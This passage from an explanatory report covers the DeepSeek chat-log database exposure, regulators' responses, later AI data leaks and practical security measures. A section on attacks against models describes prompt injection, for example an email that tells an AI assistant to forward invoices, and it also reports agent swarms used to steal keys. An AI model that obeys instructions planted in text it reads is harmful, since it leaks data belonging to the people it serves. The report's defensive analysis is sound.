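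- The US House of Representatives warned its staff on 30 January that criminals were using DeepSeek to spread malicious software.
- Virginia's governor cited research that the app could send login information to China Mobile, a state-owned company, and that it disabled encryption on some Apple devices.
- Canada's government referred to the inappropriate collection and retention of personal information.
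- The Dutch government feared espionage.
- The Czech cybersecurity agency pointed to China's intelligence law and to data handling that nobody could verify.

Australia, Belgium and the Danish parliament also imposed bans. A US bill to remove DeepSeek from all federal agencies' systems, introduced in February 2025, hadn't passed by January 2026.

The database would have been a weak argument for most of these bans, since DeepSeek had already closed it. It may still have made officials more suspicious of the company, but Christakis and Raj don't report that officials gave it as a reason for any of the bans.

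### Enforcement against a company abroad

Within three months, DeepSeek responded to the PIPC by adding a training opt-out, publishing a Korean privacy policy and stopping the prompt transfers. In Italy, it denied that the country's law applied to it. Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons for the difference. The PIPC had a record of tough penalties, including an order to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law also made it harder for foreign companies to avoid having an accountable local representative. And Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country.

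Some direct evidence supports the commercial reason. At a March 2025 briefing, the PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said DeepSeek had called the Korean market important and promised to try to comply, Asia Business Daily reported. The order of events may also matter. The PIPC asked questions first and recommended a suspension two weeks later, while the Garante banned DeepSeek within two days, leaving it with less to gain from cooperating. Christakis and Raj also point out that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and faced a dozen authorities at once.

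Greece's data protection authority got a quick result with a narrow demand. On 21 May 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, and a week later DeepSeek named a firm in Vienna. The order was easy to follow, and anyone could check whether DeepSeek had done so. Security is much harder to supervise from abroad. A foreign authority can easily see that a privacy policy is only in English, but to learn who had read the exposed database in January 2025 it would need DeepSeek's server records, and it can't search a data centre in China for them.

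It's also unclear how much the European measures affected DeepSeek's use. Christakis and Raj credit regulation with helping to keep its market share low in Europe and North America, but the many other chatbots available there may also have kept it low. They also cite a 960% rise in downloads of DeepSeek's models in the nine months after R1's release as a sign that regulation failed to slow the company worldwide. Those downloads came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer sends no chats to DeepSeek, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people were still sending chats to its servers.

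## Later exposures, and what AI companies can do to prevent them

Wiz ended its post on DeepSeek by warning the whole industry that much of the attention in AI security goes to "futuristic threats", while the real dangers often come from basic mistakes, such as leaving a database open to the internet. In the nearly two years since, researchers have found similar exposures at several other companies that store people's conversations with AI.

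### Open databases, leaked keys and shared links

The most similar later exposure came in September 2025 at Vyro AI, a Pakistani company whose apps include the chatbots Chatly and Chatbotx. Security researchers at the news site Cybernews found an unsecured server running Elasticsearch, which, like ClickHouse, is often used by companies to store and search logs. The server was leaking 116 gigabytes of user logs in real time, including login tokens, according to *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* (Today's General Counsel, 2025).

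Cybernews also found an open server with no authentication behind two AI companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. The server ran Kafka, a program that carries streams of messages between other programs. BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* reports that more than 400,000 users were affected.

In October 2026 Cybernews reported on 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, including DeepSeek's. The service had left 17.6 million files in publicly readable cloud storage, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Cybernews counted more than 144,000 chat logs, which recorded prompts, answers, times and costs. Some included home addresses and dates of birth, which users had probably typed themselves. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably an accident but couldn't confirm the cause,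 and it found no evidence of theft.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own), had a subtler version of the problem. Its founder had AI write all of the code. The site kept its data with Supabase, a database hosting service that lets a web page contain a public key and relies on separate rules to limit which rows of the database that key can read. Moltbook had no such rules. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, published in February 2026, reports that anyone could read 1.5 million API keys, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained OpenAI API keys. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the flaw independently.

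Moltbook needed four rounds of fixes, which took just under three hours. After the second round, strangers could still edit any post, and Wiz proved this by editing one.

Requiring a login doesn't help much if anyone can get one. The app Chat & Ask AI used Google's Firebase, another hosting service, with settings that let strangers register as authenticated users. 404 Media reported that an independent researcher who goes by Harry could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Bondu, which makes talking AI toys, let anyone with a Gmail account open more than 50,000 logs of children's chats, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*.

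Other incidents involved leaked credentials rather than open servers. In November 2025, Wiz's *Exposure Report* described a search for passwords and API keys on GitHub, where programmers publish code. Wiz checked the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, except the few with no presence on GitHub. It found that 65% had leaked credentials there, often in places that are easy to forget, such as deleted copies of projects. One leaked key gave access to about a thousand private models.

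In July 2026, DeepSeek chats appeared in Google's search results because users had made them public through share links. Chats with Anthropic's Claude appeared the same way that month, and TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* counted at least 200 of them. A database password would have made no difference, because share links are meant to let other people read the chat. Clearer warnings and telling search engines not to list the pages would have helped.

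In break-ins during October 2026, criminals stole access keys, billing information and customers' data from Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Cursor, a Fireworks customer that makes an AI programming tool, traced its own breach to a key it had issued to Fireworks (*An update on our recent security incident*). The key gave access to recorded AI coding sessions, some of which contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to plant a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). DeepSeek's data was exposed very differently, through an open database, but in both cases the records were more dangerous because they contained secrets.

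### How common the problem is

These cases show that the mistake keeps happening, but not how often, because the list leaves out every company that kept its databases closed. Ten exposures among 20 AI companies would be far more worrying than ten among 20,000. The list also depends on who was looking. Cybernews found three of these cases and Wiz found two, and both have a reason to look for more, since exposures give Cybernews stories and bring Wiz customers.

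Wiz's 65% is a rate of leaked secrets, not open databases, and it has no comparison group. Wiz began an earlier study by assuming that *any* company with enough code on GitHub has exposed secrets, and the AI companies leaked similar types of secrets to those it had found before. So the figure isn't evidence that AI companies are more careless than other young companies. Older companies that don't specialise in AI make the same mistakes. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *European cloud giant Nextcloud exposes staff and clients in major data breach* that Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, exposed data about its staff and clients through a misconfigured database.

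The exposure rate is better measured for apps that people build *with* AI. Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, examined 34,545 apps made with the AI app builder Lovable that kept their data with Supabase. Of these, 24,664 (71%) sent database entries to visitors who hadn't logged in (Cornelißen, 2026, *Lovable-Apps*). Many of those entries may be harmless, since a shop has to show its products to everyone. But 7,403 apps (21%) sent entries containing email addresses. Businesses will have wanted to publish some of those addresses, so the share of apps with a privacy problem is uncertain, though it is unlikely to be small.

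### Attacks on models and agents

Many security specialists think attacks on the models deserve at least as much attention as open databases. Their main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. If a company lets an AI assistant read and send its email, and a stranger writes to the company, "Forward the latest invoices to this address," the assistant may send them. Passwords and firewalls don't stop this, because the assistant has permission to read the invoices and send mail.

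Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. SQL injection is an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by telling the database which part of a request is a command and which part is data. They can't do the same for a language model, because it processes everything in its prompt as one text, with no boundary between commands and data.

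Wiz made part of this argument a year after the DeepSeek post. In its Moltbook report, it called the ability to change posts a far greater risk than data exposure alone, because an intruder could plant instructions that thousands of agents would read. An ordinary database mistake would have made an attack on AI agents possible, so the two kinds of risk are hard to separate.

The known exposures don't show which risk is greater, because researchers find open databases by scanning the internet, and those scans don't detect successful prompt injections. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, is closer to Wiz's original view. Security Magazine quotes him saying that the leaked secrets aren't "a new kind of vulnerability" but the predictable result of extremely fast development.

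Ordinary mistakes have also become more urgent to fix, because attackers now use AI agents to find and exploit them. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reported that at least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and that three of them reported signs of a "swarm" of agents. The attackers were looking for stored keys, especially keys to AI models. In late November, *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) described "explosive growth" in successful attacks of this kind over three weeks. Read, McCarthy and Ramati all work for Wiz, which sells protection against such attacks, but several of the affected companies have published their own accounts.

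A small company should probably fix basic security problems first, since the fixes are cheap and well understood. If its AI agents read text from strangers, it also needs further protections.

### How DeepSeek could have prevented or limited the exposure

The simplest measure is to give the database a private network address, such as 10.0.0.5. Routers on the public internet don't deliver traffic to such addresses, so strangers can't reach the database directly, but other machines in the company's network can still send logs to it. Engineers who work from home then need a VPN, an encrypted connection into the company's network. A small team can probably set one up in a day.

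If somebody gives the machine a public address by mistake, a firewall rule can still refuse connections to ports 8123 and 9000 unless they come from the VPN or from machines that send logs. Cloud providers usually include a firewall at no extra cost, and the rule takes minutes to write. A firewall on the machine itself may not be enough for teams that use Docker, because Docker adds its own network rules and can open a port that the firewall seems to block.

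Setting a password also takes minutes. It works better if each engineer and each program has a separate account with only the permissions it needs. The program that forwards logs only has to add lines, for example:

```
GRANT INSERT ON logs.log_stream TO forwarder;
```

If this is the account's only permission, a thief who steals its password can fill the table with rubbish but can't read any chats.

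Even careful teams sometimes forget a setting, so a company should regularly scan its own systems from outside. A small rented server, which costs a few dollars a month, can try every port on every address the company owns and raise an alarm if one is unexpectedly open. The company has an advantage over Wiz because it has a complete list of its own subdomains. But a port scan wouldn't have caught Moltbook's mistake, since Supabase answers on the normal web port. To catch that kind of mistake, the company needs a test that requests private data without logging in and fails if any comes back. Wiz's first check at Moltbook was a single request of this kind.

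Removing prompts and keys from the logs would have made an open database much less harmful. The safest method is to list the fields that a program may log and drop everything else, because a list of forbidden fields will miss whatever its author didn't think of. A log line for the question about a rash could then look like this:

```
2025-01-15 09:14:07 | chat-api | POST /chat | status 200 | 2.3 s | key=fingerprint:7c1e09 | text=312 characters
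```

The fingerprint is a short code that the program calculates from the API key. The same key always gives the same code, so engineers can find all of a customer's requests, but nobody can use the code to log in.

This measure probably takes a small team the most work, because it means changing every program that writes logs. Engineers also lose text that helps them find faults, and investigators can lose evidence. Krebs on Security (2024) described companies whose stolen Amazon keys gave thieves access to language models. None of the companies had turned on prompt logging, so they couldn't see what the thieves were doing. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text of a few requests, such as those that failed, in a separate store that few people can open.

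Logs also become less dangerous if the company deletes them sooner. ClickHouse can do this automatically:

```
ALTER TABLE logs.log_stream MODIFY TTL timestamp + INTERVAL 7 DAY;
```

DeepSeek's table covered 24 days. If traffic had been even, deleting logs after seven days would have left about 29% of the lines exposed. Setting that limit takes a minute, but engineers then can't investigate a fault that a customer reports after two weeks. They can delete only the text early and keep times and status codes for longer.

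The company also has to quickly replace any API keys that strangers could have read. In 2024, researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately published an Amazon key, and somebody was using it within minutes, according to Krebs on Security. Read and McCarthy followed two keys that attackers stole from a supplier in 2026 and tested within 30 minutes. Four days later, the attackers began using one of them heavily, making about 800,000 requests in 30 hours before the key's owner stopped them. Replacing that key within a day or two would have prevented almost all the misuse. Companies hesitate because a customer's software stops working when its key does, and a team that has never practised replacing keys may need days to do it safely.

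Access records, such as ClickHouse's query log, show which account read what and how much data it received. The company should copy them to another machine, where an intruder can't erase them. Storage is cheap, but somebody has to review the records or write alarms for unusual queries. Alarms can also fail. At Uber, another customer of Fireworks, an attacker used the supplier's valid login to read driver's licence data without triggering Uber's alerts, according to David.

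If DeepSeek had published a security contact, Wiz wouldn't have had to guess email addresses. Companies usually do this with a text file called `security.txt` at a standard place on their website, which gives an address for reports and an expiry date. The file takes minutes to create, though somebody then has to read the reports, including many worthless ones. Without a contact, warnings often get lost. In Wiz's study of leaked secrets, almost half of Wiz's warnings didn't reach the company or got no reply.

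Finally, users need to know what happened so that they can protect themselves. Notion, which makes workplace software, set a good example in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). It gave a dated timeline, said what kind of chats the attackers had obtained, let affected customers review the data and told them to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat. It wrote to those customers one day after Fireworks confirmed which data was involved. Such a notice takes up support time and causes some embarrassment. It is much easier to write if the company has kept good access records.

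### What governments recommend and what the law requires

Governments recommend most of these measures in voluntary guidance. The UK published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025, two days after Wiz's post. The code recommends that AI companies control access to their systems, keep records of user and system activity, prepare for incidents and publish a way to report flaws. In May 2025, American security agencies and their partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued *AI Data Security*, which recommends encryption, access controls and secure deletion. It also discusses at length how attackers can tamper with training data, a risk that has little to do with open log databases.

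The binding rules are more general and mostly come from data protection law:

| Measure | EU law (GDPR) | Chinese law (Personal Information Protection Law) |
|---|---|---|
| Private address, firewall, password, scans | Article 32: security suited to the risk, with regular testing | Article 51: technical protection and limits on staff access |
| Less text in logs, short retention | Article 5: no more data than necessary, for no longer than necessary | Articles 6 and 19: minimal collection and the shortest necessary storage |
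| Notice after a breach | Articles 33 and 34 | Article 57 |

Neither law specifies which ports a company must close or how many days it should keep a log. The company chooses its own measures and must be able to defend them, which would be very hard under either law if it left a chat database without a password. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to maintain cybersecurity, but this duty covers the model and its physical infrastructure, not users' chats specifically.

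### What customers can ask a supplier

A business that sends data to an AI company usually can't inspect the company's log database, so it has to ask what the company keeps. AI companies often promise "zero data retention", which may be less reassuring than it sounds. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* warns that the phrase covers several separate promises with different conditions.

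Fireworks had promised Notion by contract not to keep its data. After the break-in, Notion discovered that Fireworks had kept some anyway, according to Cornelißen's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). Fireworks said that its live model service keeps no data by default and that it had no evidence of prompts leaking from that service, according to 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026). Both statements may be true if Notion's chats came from another part of the service. Fireworks has a separate account-wide setting for zero retention, which is off by default and doesn't delete files that customers uploaded earlier for batch jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026).

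So a customer should ask whether the promise covers logs, backups, uploaded files and failed requests, and whether the protection has to be switched on. The customer should also ask who at the supplier can read prompts, how long they stay readable and how soon the supplier will report a breach. Fireworks warned Notion about possible access to customer data on 6 November, 13 days after the second break-in.

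Customers can also limit the damage. David advises them to send as little data as possible, restrict each key they give a supplier to one purpose and to known network addresses, and practise cutting a supplier off. Notion disconnected Fireworks by the morning after its first warning and deleted its data there a day later, but the attackers already had the chats.
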